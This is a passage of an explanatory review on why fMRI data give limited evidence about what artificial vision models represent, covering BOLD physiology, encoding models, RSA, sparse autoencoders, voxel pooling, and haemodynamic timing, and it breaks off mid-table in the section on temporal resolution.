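# The limits of fMRI as evidence about what artificial vision models represent

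## How fMRI is used to judge vision models

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity from outside the head by tracking changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons after a delay. Artificial vision models are neural networks that turn images or video into lists of numbers, called activations, which are used to label objects, match pictures with captions or generate new frames. To compare a model with the brain, researchers show the same images to people in a scanner and to the model, then measure how closely the activations match the recorded brain responses. Alignment is the general term for such a match.

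Deep networks became a common tool of vision science over the past decade because they approach human visual abilities and predict neural activity well, as Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues describe in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026). Researchers now rank dozens of models by how well they align with the brain and treat the ranking as a hint about what shapes human vision. Others, such as Mao, Xu and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025), use brain regions to interpret what parts of a network do. They start from the premise that science understands the brain much better than it understands deep networks.

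### What the scanner measures

When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, they use more oxygen, and blood flow to the patch increases by more than they need. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in classic measurements of human sensory cortex, the percentage rise in blood flow was roughly two to four times that in oxygen use. The surplus blood flushes out haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen. This deoxygenated haemoglobin weakens the magnetic resonance signal, so removing it strengthens the signal. The result is called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Its changes are small. In the regions that a mental arithmetic task activated, Epp and colleagues measured a rise of 6.5% in blood flow, 3.1% in oxygen use and only 0.37% in BOLD.

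In the same experiment, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the BOLD signal in about 40% of the voxels (small blocks of tissue) with a significant BOLD change, which is a reason to interpret the signal carefully. However, the 40 participants did arithmetic and recalled memories, and the mismatch was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions outside the visual system. The standard reading of BOLD is best supported in sensory cortex, so the finding matters less for studies of vision than the 40% figure suggests.

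BOLD also tracks some kinds of neural activity better than others. The review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* reports that it is more closely tied to local field potentials, the slow voltage changes that accompany incoming signals and local processing, than to the spikes neurons use to send signals onward. A model's activations are the values one layer passes to the next, so comparing them with BOLD means comparing the model's equivalent of output with a signal that reflects input and local processing more than output.

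Blood flow responds slowly to a stimulus. In the healthy control group of *Assessment of Small Vessel Function Using 7T MRI*, a half-second visual stimulus produced a BOLD response in visual cortex that began after 1.7 seconds, peaked at 4.3 seconds and stayed above half its peak height for 4 seconds.

The scanner returns one BOLD value per voxel at each time step. A voxel is typically one to three millimetres wide. Researchers often analyse all the voxels in a named part of the cortex together, and call that part a region of interest (ROI). Examples include V1, the first cortical stage of vision, and the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces.

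### From one image to one number per voxel

The largest public collection of this kind is the Natural Scenes Dataset. *A massive 7T fMRI dataset* (Allen, Naselaris and Kay, 2022) describes the dataset and its methods, which show how researchers turn the brain's response to a photograph into a number.

A participant lies in the scanner and looks at a dot in the middle of a screen. Each photograph appears for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap, and the participant reports whether they have seen it earlier in the experiment. The scanner takes an image of the whole brain every 1.6 seconds, so a five-minute run with 62 or 63 photographs yields fewer than 190 values for each voxel.

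The response to one photograph is still near its height when the next appears, so each of those values mixes the responses to several photographs. To separate them, researchers assume that the responses add up, and fit an equation to the voxel's whole time series:

y(t) = Σₖ βₖ h(t − tₖ) + n(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the BOLD value at time t, tₖ is the time when photograph k appeared, and h is the haemodynamic response function, the typical rise and fall of BOLD after a brief stimulus. The term n(t) represents disturbances that the researchers can estimate, and ε(t) represents what remains. The response estimate, or beta, is βₖ, which scales h up or down for photograph k. It is expressed as the percentage change in BOLD relative to a grey screen with no image, as *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* explains.

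Head movement, scanner drift, bodily rhythms and thermal noise all disturb the fit. *Improving the accuracy of single-trial fMRI response estimates using GLMsingle* (Prince, Charest and colleagues, 2022) describes GLMsingle, the software that many groups use to reduce these effects. It picks the best of 20 candidate curves h for each voxel, since blood vessels differ from place to place. It estimates n(t) from voxels whose activity is unrelated to the experiment. It also shrinks the betas by an amount chosen for each voxel, which stabilizes the estimates for photographs shown close together in time. These steps make the betas much more repeatable. They also mean that the "brain response" a vision model has to predict is the output of a fitted model, with its own assumptions about timing and noise.

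As a last step, researchers commonly standardise each voxel's betas within a run and average them over repeated showings, as in *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*. If a voxel gave standardised betas of 1.1, 0.2 and 0.8 for three showings of the same photograph, its entry for that photograph would be 0.7. The analysis keeps only this value, with no record of what happened in the voxel during the three seconds or in what order.

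### The two main datasets

The other dataset that recurs in this literature, BOLD Moments, uses video. In *Modeling short visual events through the BOLD moments video fMRI dataset*, Lahner, Dwivedi and colleagues (2024) chose three-second clips of everyday events, such as someone opening a door, because a clip of that length can show one complete action without running into the next.

| | Natural Scenes Dataset | BOLD Moments |
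|---|---|---|
| Magnet strength | 7 tesla | 3 tesla |
| Voxel width | 1.8 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Time between brain images | 1.6 s | 1.75 s |
| People | 8 | 10 |
| Stimuli | photographs, on screen for 3 s | silent clips, 3 s long |
| Different stimuli per person | 9,000–10,000 | 1,102 |
| Showings of each stimulus | up to 3 | 3 for 1,000 clips, 10 for 102 clips |
| Trials per person | 22,000–30,000 | 4,020 |
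| Task | say whether the photograph is a repeat | report brightness changes in a central cross |

A stronger magnet improves the signal-to-noise ratio, which allows smaller voxels. A BOLD Moments voxel has nearly three times the volume of one in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, Allen and colleagues also screened 14 people and invited the eight with the best data. They note that data quality would have been lower without this screening. Even so, for a typical voxel in visual cortex, only 36% of the variance in the averaged responses comes from the images. A perfect model would reach a correlation of 0.60 with such a voxel.

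Most photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset were shown to only one participant. All eight participants were meant to see a shared set of 1,000, but four missed some sessions, so studies that need the same repeated images from all eight use a set of 515. In BOLD Moments, every participant saw every clip. The test set is the 102 clips shown ten times, and averaging over ten showings instead of three reduces random error by a factor of about 1.8. Lahner and colleagues released the responses in two versions, one with nine successive one-second estimates per clip and one with a single beta per clip. Höfling and colleagues use the single-beta version.

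### Why use human brain data at all

A vision benchmark with labelled images tests only a model's final answers, but two networks can reach the same answers through different intermediate stages. Researchers can compare these stages with brain recordings, which come from the system whose abilities the models are meant to match.

fMRI stands out among brain recordings for its coverage. The areas that support human vision take up about a third of the cerebral cortex, according to a figure that Allen and colleagues cite. A whole-brain scan measures all of them at once, from V1 to the areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, whereas an electrode records only from where it is placed. fMRI also needs no surgery, so healthy volunteers can come back for dozens of sessions.

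The recordings also contain a lot of information about the image. Adamič, Avelino and colleagues (2024), in *Progress Towards Decoding Visual Imagery via fNIRS*, trained a decoder on the Natural Scenes participant with the cleanest data. Given a response to a new photograph, it picked the right one out of 300 candidates 93% of the time, compared with 0.3% for guessing. When they blurred the data to voxels nine millimetres wide, the decoder was still right 71% of the time, and with voxels of about two centimetres it was right 20% of the time. A good part of the information therefore lies in coarse patterns across the cortex, so success in identifying images is weak evidence that the recordings preserve the fine detail of the neural code.

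fMRI data can contain enough signal to train a vision network from scratch. Allen and colleagues trained one on responses in the early and intermediate visual areas. It did poorly when trained on little data, but with the full dataset it predicted new responses about as well as AlexNet, a network trained to recognise objects. A version trained on data from several people at once did slightly better.

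### Encoding models

An encoding model predicts each voxel's response from a vision model's activations. The researcher runs every image through the network, reads off the activations of one layer, and looks for a weighted sum of them that reproduces the voxel's betas. The usual method is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w to minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where y holds the voxel's responses to the training images and X has one row of activations per image. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The researcher then applies the weights to images that played no part in the fit, and scores the predictions ŷ:

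R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean response ȳ. Some studies report the correlation between predicted and measured responses instead.

For example, a network might have a single unit whose activations for three training images are −1, 0 and 1, while the voxel's responses are −0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. The best weight is 0.7 without a penalty, and setting λ = 0.8 shrinks it to 0.5. Three new images produce activations of −2, 0 and 2, so the responses predicted with the smaller weight are −1, 0 and 1. If the measured responses are −1.2, 0.4 and 0.8, R² is 1 − 0.24/2.24, or about 0.89.

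Real fits are far larger. Höfling and colleagues compress each layer's activations to 5,919 numbers and fit a weight to each, using 1,000 training clips. With more weights than clips, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly, and the penalty determines which set is chosen. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that the penalty amounts to a prior assumption that each weight is probably close to zero. An encoding score therefore depends on this assumption as well as on the activations. Many studies also divide the score by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the score a perfect model could reach on such noisy data.

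The weighted sum makes sense because a voxel pools many neurons, and nobody knows in advance which of a network's units correspond to them. The fitted weights stand in for that pooling. But they also make the comparison flexible, so a network can score highly even when its activations need heavy reweighting before they resemble the brain's.

How widely a model's score generalizes depends on the test images. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish between testing on new measurements of the same images, new images of the same kind, and images of a different kind. A good score on new holiday snapshots does not show that the model would also do well on line drawings.

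### Representational similarity analysis

*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed comparing a model with a brain region by checking whether the same images evoke similar activity patterns in each. For example, if a cat and a dog evoke similar patterns in the region, they should also evoke similar activations in a model that matches it. This method, known as RSA, does not require matching individual model units to voxels.

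For every pair of images i and j, the researcher computes a dissimilarity, commonly one minus the correlation r between the two response patterns:

D(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the list of responses to image i across the voxels of a region or the units of a layer. The values for all pairs of images form a representational dissimilarity matrix. The RSA score is the correlation between the brain's matrix and the model's across these pairs.

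Suppose a region has three voxels, and a cat evokes the pattern (1, 2, 3), a dog (1, 3, 2) and a car (3, 2, 1). The dissimilarities are 0.5 for cat and dog, 2 for cat and car, and 1.5 for dog and car. A model layer with a thousand units might give 0.2, 0.9 and 1.3 for the same pairs. The two lists correlate at 0.76. The cat and dog are the closest pair in both, but the cat is further from the car in the brain region, while the dog is further from it in the model layer. The 102 test clips of BOLD Moments give 5,151 pairs instead of three.

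RSA in this form fits no weights, so it works with fewer images. It is also stricter, and *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* prefers it for that reason. The paper argues that a good model of a region should contain the same mix of features as the region, and that reweighting would let a model with a different mix do well anyway. But plain RSA counts every unit equally, so it may lower a model's score for a mismatch that comes from how voxels sample neurons. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend a compromise, such as one adjustable weight per layer or group of units.

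The method detects structure that people share. When Allen and colleagues compared matrices across their eight participants, one person's V1 matrix was more similar to other people's V1 matrices than to the matrices for their other regions.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Encoding models and RSA compare whole layers, but researchers who want to know what happens inside a network ask about its features. A feature is a single unit, or a fixed combination of units (a direction in activation space), that stands for something in the image, such as fur or a wheel.

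Single units are often poor candidates, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two units can store three features if fur is the direction (1, 0), wheels (−0.5, 0.87) and printed text (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit then changes with all three. This works as long as the features seldom occur together.

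A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector a as a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds a from the list. In the version that Mao and colleagues use, the two steps are

z = ReLU(Wa + b) and â = Wᵀz

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each row of W is one feature direction in the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

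L = ‖â − a‖² + α‖z‖₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, which encourages the model to use few features. The constant α sets the trade-off between them.

In the example, let W hold the three directions and b be zero. An image of fur alone gives a = (1, 0). Multiplying by W yields 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU leaves (1, 0, 0), so only the fur feature is active and the SAE rebuilds a exactly. If fur and wheels appear together, both features are active, but at half strength, so the rebuilt activation is too small. Real dictionaries are large. Mao and colleagues use 16 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, or 12,288 features for a layer 768 wide.

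Training an SAE does not label its features, so researchers usually label each one by looking at the images that activate it most. A newer proposal is to label a feature by matching it to a brain region.

### Three claims that a high score is used to support

The most modest claim is that a model predicts brain responses to images. Scores on held-out images test this directly, but only for images of the kind tested. A model that passes is useful regardless of how it works internally. For example, researchers can use it to try out an experiment on a computer before booking scanner time.

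Saying that a model represents images as the brain does is a larger claim than saying that it predicts brain responses. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, explain why a single prediction score cannot support the larger claim. A region's response to an image is a list with one entry per voxel. Across many images, these lists vary along several independent directions, and the score averages over them. Suppose 80% of a region's predictable variance separates indoor from outdoor scenes, while the rest separates faces, tools and food. A model that captures only the indoor-outdoor distinction would reach 80% of the best possible R² without distinguishing faces, tools and food. Höfling and colleagues likewise distinguish a predictive tool from a computational model of visual cortex, and ask for stronger evidence for the latter.

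One model can predict fMRI responses better than another for reasons other than processing video more like the brain does. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (Bang, Chung and Kim, 2026) compared two video generators on BOLD Moments. Activations from a network generating the next second of a clip scored 0.334 after correction for noise, and those from a related network reconstructing the clip itself scored 0.301. Bang, Chung and Kim connect this advantage with the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see. But the first network received the clean clip and the second a clip with noise added, and the first had also been trained further. Either difference might explain a gap of that size.

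The most specific claim is that a given model feature represents what a given brain region codes for. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against the feature fallacy, a term they credit to the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen, which means taking a model's success as confirmation of the particular features that went into it. Suppose an encoding model predicts a voxel's response as 0.6 times a face feature plus 0.2 times a body feature. A model that instead uses "faces and bodies together", (face + body)/√2, and "faces rather than bodies", (face − body)/√2, makes exactly the same predictions with weights of about 0.57 and 0.28. The sum of the squared weights is 0.40 in both cases, so the ridge penalty does not favour either pair. More data or a better scanner would not help, because both pairs give the same prediction for every image. RSA with ordinary Euclidean distances cannot distinguish them either.

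An SAE settles on one set of features because that set makes the model's activations sparse, and the brain data don't affect the result. Mao and colleagues match single features to single voxels, which avoids the exact tie because a "face" feature and a "faces and bodies together" feature will usually correlate differently with the same voxel. But labeling a feature this way assumes that the voxel itself represents only one thing.

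## Spatial resolution: what finer recordings show that voxels miss

That assumption is hard to defend, because so many neurons share a voxel. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, voxels are 1.8 mm wide, or 5.8 mm³ in volume. Human cortex has roughly 20,000 to 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, depending on the area, so a voxel full of cortex contains about 120,000 to 230,000. For the 2.5 mm voxels of BOLD Moments, the range is about 310,000 to 625,000. Voxels that overlap with white matter or a large blood vessel contain fewer. A layer of a vision model often has only about a thousand units, and a researcher can read each one separately.

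### Two groups of neurons in one voxel

Pooling does little harm when all the neurons in a voxel respond alike, but it can hide information when they respond differently. *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (Dubois, 2013) gives the example of a voxel with equal numbers of neurons tuned to Brad Pitt and to Tom Cruise. The voxel responds equally to both actors, even though its neurons distinguish them perfectly.

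Suppose that half the neurons in a voxel fire 10 times a second for face A and twice a second for face B, and the other half do the reverse. The average firing rate is then 6 times a second for either face. If the fMRI signal is proportional to that average, the voxel's response is the same for both faces.

The same neurons could instead be clustered, with 80% of those in one voxel favouring face A and 80% of those in its neighbour favouring face B. Face A would then produce averages of 8.4 and 3.6 in the two voxels, and face B would produce 3.6 and 8.4. A classifier trained on the pattern across voxels could tell the faces apart, even though the average over the pair would still be 6 for both faces. Neuroscientists call this approach multivoxel pattern analysis, or decoding.

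Most real arrangements lie between these extremes. If a fraction p of a voxel's neurons favours face A, the voxel's responses to the two faces differ by 8(2p − 1). When each neuron's preference is a separate coin toss, p is close to one half, and the typical size of the difference is

8/√n

where n is the number of neurons. For 200,000 neurons that comes to 0.018 spikes a second, or 0.3% of the average response. If the neurons instead come in clumps of 1,000 that share a preference, n is the number of clumps, 200, and the difference grows to 0.57 spikes a second, or about 9% of the average. The neurons carry the same information in both cases. Only their arrangement has changed, and with it the chance that fMRI picks the information up.

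### How blood vessels spread the signal

A voxel's signal also reflects activity outside the voxel. BOLD depends on deoxygenated haemoglobin, which blood carries away from the neurons that used the oxygen, first into small veins that run up through the cortex and then into larger ones on the surface. A vein that crosses one voxel can drain tissue a few millimetres away. Earlier studies of V1 put the spread at 2 to 4 mm (the width of the blur at half its height), according to *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Neurophysiological Maps Underlying fMRI of Macaque Temporal Lobe* (Issa, Papanastassiou and DiCarlo, 2013).

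Those studies inferred the blur from the known anatomy of V1. Issa and colleagues measured it directly in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area involved in recognising objects. They scanned the monkeys while showing them faces, other objects, scrambled objects and artificial shapes. Three years later they recorded from about 1,900 sites in the same brains, using X-rays to locate each electrode to within about 0.3 mm.

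The neural maps had repeatable structure finer than a millimetre, while the fMRI maps had little below 2.5 mm. At first the two kinds of map agreed only in part. Blurring the neural maps more than doubled their correlation with the fMRI maps, and none of the other transformations the researchers tried improved it significantly. An fMRI map of this region therefore resembles a smoothed copy of the neural one.

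This is good evidence for the ordinary use of fMRI, finding areas several millimetres wide that respond to a category such as faces. It also eases the worry that BOLD follows a neuron's input more than its output, because spikes, once blurred, predicted the fMRI maps as well as local field potentials did. The comparison has some weaknesses, including the three-year gap and the 2.5 mm smoothing of the fMRI maps before most of the analyses, but the main findings held without smoothing.

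A simple formula shows how quickly blur removes fine detail. Imagine smooth stripes of activity that repeat every λ millimetres across the cortex, and a bell-shaped blur that is w millimetres wide at half its height. The fraction of the stripes' contrast that survives is

exp(−3.56 (w/λ)²)

With a blur of 2.5 mm, stripes that repeat every 10 mm keep 80% of their contrast, and stripes that repeat every 5 mm keep 41%. Stripes that repeat every 2 mm keep only 0.4%, which measurement noise would easily hide.

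### What high-resolution fMRI has resolved

In human V1, neurons that respond mainly to one eye form bands roughly a millimetre wide, called ocular dominance columns. The bands alternate between the two eyes, so the pattern repeats about every 2 mm. Orientation columns, which group neurons that respond to lines at the same angle, are similarly fine. By the formula above, reducing the blur from 2.5 mm to 1 mm would raise the surviving contrast of a 2 mm pattern from 0.4% to 41%.

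Researchers have mapped both kinds of column in people using 7-tesla scanners, voxels less than a millimetre wide along the cortical surface, and scanning methods that suppress the signal from large veins. The abstract of the talk *Mesoscale functional magnetic resonance imaging at 3T in awake behaving monkeys* describes this work as confirming in humans the columns already known from monkeys. The limits of fMRI therefore depend on how researchers use it, and most comparisons with vision models use datasets with larger voxels, which cover the whole visual system but do not resolve its columns.

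Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mesoscale functional organization of face and body areas in the macaque brain*, combined single-cell recordings with fMRI voxels of 0.22 mm³, about 1/27 the volume of those in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They found that higher visual areas selective for faces, bodies and objects are divided into smaller functional units. An analysis that treats a face area as one region of interest averages over these units. Even a 0.22 mm³ voxel pools thousands of neurons.

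### When BOLD and oxygen use move in opposite directions

Smaller voxels do not solve every problem, because the link between neural activity and blood oxygen can vary from one patch of cortex to the next. Epp and colleagues, for example, found a mismatch between BOLD and oxygen use in about 40% of responsive voxels.

The experiment compared the arithmetic and memory tasks with a simple control task and with rest. In a single session, the researchers recorded ordinary BOLD and also measured blood flow, blood volume and two magnetic properties of the tissue. From these they estimated the fraction of oxygen that the tissue extracts from the blood. Oxygen use is then

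blood flow × extracted fraction × oxygen content of arterial blood

When blood flow rises by more than oxygen use, as in the regions that arithmetic activated, the tissue extracts a smaller fraction of the oxygen delivered, and BOLD rises. If flow does not keep up with oxygen use, the tissue extracts a larger fraction, and BOLD can fall even though oxygen use has risen.

Epp and colleagues observed both outcomes in the same voxels, mostly in the default mode network. The memory task raised BOLD by 0.32% and oxygen use by 3.54%. Arithmetic lowered BOLD by 0.29% but still raised oxygen use by 1.68%. A researcher who had only the BOLD data would conclude that the memory task activated these voxels and arithmetic suppressed them.

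Across the cortex, negative BOLD responses were less reliable than positive ones. During arithmetic, oxygen use rose in 66% of the voxels where BOLD fell, and it fell in 31% of the voxels where BOLD rose. A replication with ten people and matched voxel sizes found opposite changes in 40% of each group of voxels. These percentages are less certain than the group averages, because direct measurements were too noisy in single voxels and one component of the oxygen estimate came from the BOLD scan itself.

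*Task-evoked deactivations* adds evidence from glucose, the brain's main fuel. During one of its two tasks, glucose use increased in the posterior cingulate cortex, part of the default mode network, although BOLD there did not rise. In visual cortex, BOLD and glucose use rose together, which supports the usual reading of positive responses to images. Negative responses need more care, because a feature's negative weight in an encoding model does not prove that the feature makes neurons less active.

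Some kinds of neuron may also contribute more than others to the pooled signal. *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* recorded 157 neurons in the face-selective cortex of five macaques during scanning, using implanted bundles of fine wires that each fit within about a cubic millimetre. It linked fMRI connectivity to inhibitory interneurons, cells that mostly dampen the activity of their neighbours. The monkeys were sitting in the dark, so it is unclear how far this applies to responses to images.

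### Faces that neurons distinguish and voxels do not

Macaques have six face patches in each hemisphere, small areas that respond more to faces than to other things. These patches are a good place to find out what a voxel misses because researchers can both scan them and record from their neurons. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) did this in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* for two properties of a face, its identity and the angle from which it is seen.

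In *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, the science blogger Neuroskeptic describes a study in which monkeys looked at photographs of five men, each from five angles. The researchers had electrode recordings from four monkeys and fMRI scans from five, with one animal in both groups. They tried to decode the viewpoint and the man's identity from each kind of data.

Dubois and colleagues could easily decode viewpoint from the voxels of every face patch, in agreement with the neurons. They could not decode identity from the fMRI patterns, even in the patches nearest the front of the brain, where neurons carried strong information about which man was in the photograph. The contrast was sharpest in a patch called AL, where neurons encode both properties. A general failure of the scan in AL would not explain this result, because it would have affected viewpoint as well.

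Dubois describes an earlier version of the study in which fMRI missed information that recordings from neurons picked up, even though the conditions favoured fMRI. The two scanned monkeys saw photographs of four men, each photograph in its own 24-second block. The voxels were 1 mm wide, and the monkeys received an injected contrast agent that on average triples the contrast-to-noise ratio of BOLD. In AM, the patch furthest forward, the responses of 159 neurons predicted almost perfectly which man was shown. The 95 AM voxels in one monkey and 116 in the other, which pooled the activity of millions of neurons, did no better than chance.

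The thesis also applied RSA, and the dissimilarity matrices from neurons and voxels were clearly correlated. When Dubois shuffled the identity labels but left the viewpoints alone, the correlation barely changed. Shuffling the viewpoints instead reduced it to chance, so the agreement came almost entirely from viewpoint. A vision model that distinguished viewpoints but could not tell the men apart might match these voxels about as well as a model that did both.

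Noise doesn't seem to explain the result. fMRI signals tend to be weaker towards the front of the temporal lobe, but signal quality in one monkey's AM was similar to that in the other monkey's AL, where viewpoint decoding worked. Nor does it seem that too few neurons respond to any one man to affect blood flow, since the code for identity in AL was no sparser than the code for viewpoint.

Clustering fitted the results better. In AL, neurons within a millimetre of each other tended to favour the same viewpoint, but their preferences for particular men were no more alike than expected by chance, which is close to the coin-toss case in the worked example. In AM, neighbouring neurons shared identity preferences only weakly. Dubois and colleagues gave the same explanation in the published paper.

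The comparison between neurons and voxels was imperfect. In the earlier version, the neurons came from different monkeys than the scans, and Dubois assembled each "population" from cells recorded over many sessions. As a check, Dubois analysed 28 AM neurons from one of the scanned monkeys and found that they also carried information about identity. Dubois calls identity "very difficult" to detect with fMRI rather than "impossible", because methods may improve.

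A technique called fMRI adaptation was supposed to detect separate groups of neurons even when they are intermixed within a voxel. Neurons respond less when a stimulus repeats, so a voxel with separate groups for different men should respond less to a series of photographs of one man than to a series of different men. Dubois reports that the lab tried this in both scanned monkeys and found no consistent effect for identity or viewpoint, even though viewpoint was easy to decode from the same patches.

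Tsantani (2021) lists several human studies that distinguished face identities from fMRI patterns in the fusiform face area and other face-selective regions, so the macaque result does not mean that fMRI can never separate individuals. Human cortex may cluster identities more than macaque cortex does, or the faces in those studies may have differed in other ways that fMRI can detect. The macaque photographs had such a difference, as one of the four men was visibly brighter in them than the others. In one monkey, the fMRI classifier recognised him well from two of the patches, which Dubois attributes to the brightness.

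### Decoding without fine detail

Successful decoding does not show that the scanner has captured the neural code in detail. When Adamič and colleagues blurred the Natural Scenes Dataset to 9 mm voxels, about 125 times fewer than before, their decoder, MindEye, still chose correctly among 300 photographs 71% of the time. With voxels of about 1.4 cm, accuracy dropped to 33%.

A piece of cortex 9 mm across contains several million neurons. Averaging over that area removes any pattern that repeats every millimetre or two, but preserves large-scale organisation, such as the separation between areas that respond to faces and to places, and the layout of the visual field across early visual cortex. That may be enough to choose among 300 photographs, which takes just over eight bits of information. Nine independent areas that each reliably gave one of two responses could distinguish 512. The wrong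 candidates were also random photographs, so many would have differed from the right one in obvious ways.

Adamič and colleagues also used the decoder to generate pictures from the blurred data, and judged those made from 9 mm voxels comparable to those made from the original scans. But MindEye builds on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a vast number of pictures, which can add convincing texture and detail by itself. A detailed reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the scan captured that detail.

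The test used only one participant, and the researchers did not tune the decoder for coarse voxels. They describe the result as a first-order estimate. The fall from 93% to 71% shows that the smaller voxels contained useful information, some of which could come from fine clusters. As in the clumps of 1,000 neurons, a slight imbalance inside each voxel can help a classifier without revealing how the neurons are arranged or what each one responds to.

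### Mixed populations inside face areas

Electrode recordings confirm that fMRI finds real concentrations of face neurons. *Neurophysiological Organization of the Middle Face Patch in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Aparicio, Issa and DiCarlo, 2016) found that strongly face-selective sites were far more common inside the macaque's middle face patch than outside it. But the change was gradual, so the patch was not a uniform block of face neurons with a sharp border.

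A single voxel can contain many sites that respond more to faces than to other objects and many that don't. Issa and colleagues compare these responses in three example voxels from one monkey. In the first voxel, 93% of the recorded sites responded more to faces, and the fMRI signal was 0.30% higher for faces. In the second, only 54% of the sites responded more to faces, but the signal was still 0.14% higher for them. In the third, none of the sites responded more to faces, and the signal was 0.58% lower for them.

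The size of the fMRI effect also didn't reliably indicate the size of the neural effect. The average difference in firing was 133 spikes a second in the first voxel and only 16, in the opposite direction, in the third, yet the third had the larger fMRI difference. These voxels were chosen as illustrations. The percentages for individual voxels are rough, because that monkey had an average of only 4.4 recording sites per voxel.

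*Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* reports similar evidence from people. It describes recordings from 78 units, some of them single neurons and others small groups of neurons, in five patients who had electrodes implanted before epilepsy surgery. Scans had shown that every recording site was in face-selective cortex. All five patients had units that responded to faces and units that responded to places.

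### Matching a model feature to a voxel

If a sparse autoencoder found a feature in a vision model that is active for one man's face from any angle, a researcher might look for voxels that respond in the same way. In the macaque experiment, this search would probably have failed in AM, even though neurons there carried this kind of information. The failure would therefore be weak evidence that the brain lacks such a feature. A failed search would be more informative for a feature that the brain is known to cluster, such as viewpoint in AL, if the data were clean enough to reveal a match.

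A successful match has a different weakness. Take a voxel in which 60% of the neurons respond only to faces and 40% only to places, and show it equal numbers of faces, places and other images. Its average responses are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Three candidate model features would correlate with it as follows:

| Model feature | Faces | Places | Other images | Correlation with the voxel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
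| Faces only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Places only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Faces or places | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |

If some neurons in a voxel respond to faces and others respond to places, a model feature for "faces or places" matches the voxel best, even though no neuron in it responds to both. Superposition can produce model units that respond to unrelated things in this way. A sparse autoencoder might correctly split such a unit into a face feature and a place feature, but each would then match the voxel less well than the original unit did.

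## Temporal resolution: what faster recordings show that fMRI misses

Each fMRI voxel combines activity over time as well as across neurons. The brain's response to a photograph changes within tens of milliseconds, but the blood signal fMRI measures takes seconds to rise and fall. Most image models process an image in ordered layers but have no time course, so the claim that a layer matches a stage of human vision is partly a claim about timing.

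### The haemodynamic response

The BOLD response peaks within a few seconds of an image appearing but takes 12 to 20 seconds to fade completely (Iyer, Tu and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, describes a decoder that identifies which of 50 photographs a person is looking at while the scan is still running. With data up to 7.9 seconds after the photograph appeared, it was right 36% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 58% with a wait of about 29 seconds, and to 66% with a wait until the end of the five-minute run. Part of the gain probably came from separating overlapping responses to photographs shown close together in time. The test had only one participant.

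Blood flow smooths the signal before the scanner samples it, so scanning more often does not remove the delay. In *The temporal specificity of BOLD fMRI*, Gomez, Polimeni and Lewis (2024) measured this smoothing in V1 with a flickering checkerboard whose contrast rose and fell every 20, 10 or 5 seconds. They scanned 12 people at 7 tesla, taking an image every 0.87 seconds. When the cycle shortened from 20 to 5 seconds, voxels kept close to 25% of their response amplitude in one part of V1 and less than 18% in another. An earlier experiment they cite detected BOLD responses to cycles as short as 1.3 seconds, but signals that fast are usually too weak to measure in single voxels.

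If n(s) is the neural activity at time s and h is the haemodynamic response function, the BOLD signal is approximately

y(t) = ∫ n(s) h(t − s) ds

When the neural activity lasts a small fraction of a second, this simplifies to

y(t) ≈ N h(t − m)

where N is the total activity and m is its average time. BOLD then depends on how much activity there was and roughly when it was centred, and almost nothing else about its time course survives.

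Suppose each neuron in one group fires 60 times a second for 100 milliseconds, then 15 times a second for the next 200. This resembles the usual pattern in visual cortex, which *Rethinking simultaneous suppression in visual cortex via compressive spatiotemporal population receptive fields* describes as a strong burst of 100 to 200 milliseconds followed by a weaker sustained response. Each neuron in a second group does the reverse, firing 15 times a second for 200 milliseconds and then 60 times a second for 100. Every neuron fires nine spikes, but the mean spike time is 100 milliseconds in the first group and 200 in the second.

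For h, take the main peak of a standard curve that Kim, Kupers and colleagues (2024) describe in *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Population Receptive Fields in Human Visual Cortex with fMRI*. It peaks at 5.4 seconds and is 5.2 seconds wide at half its height. The BOLD responses, as percentages of their peak, are then:

| Seconds after the image appears | Early burst | Late burst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 8% |
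| 4 | 75% | 72% |
| 6 | 98% | 98% |
| 8 | 61% | 63% |

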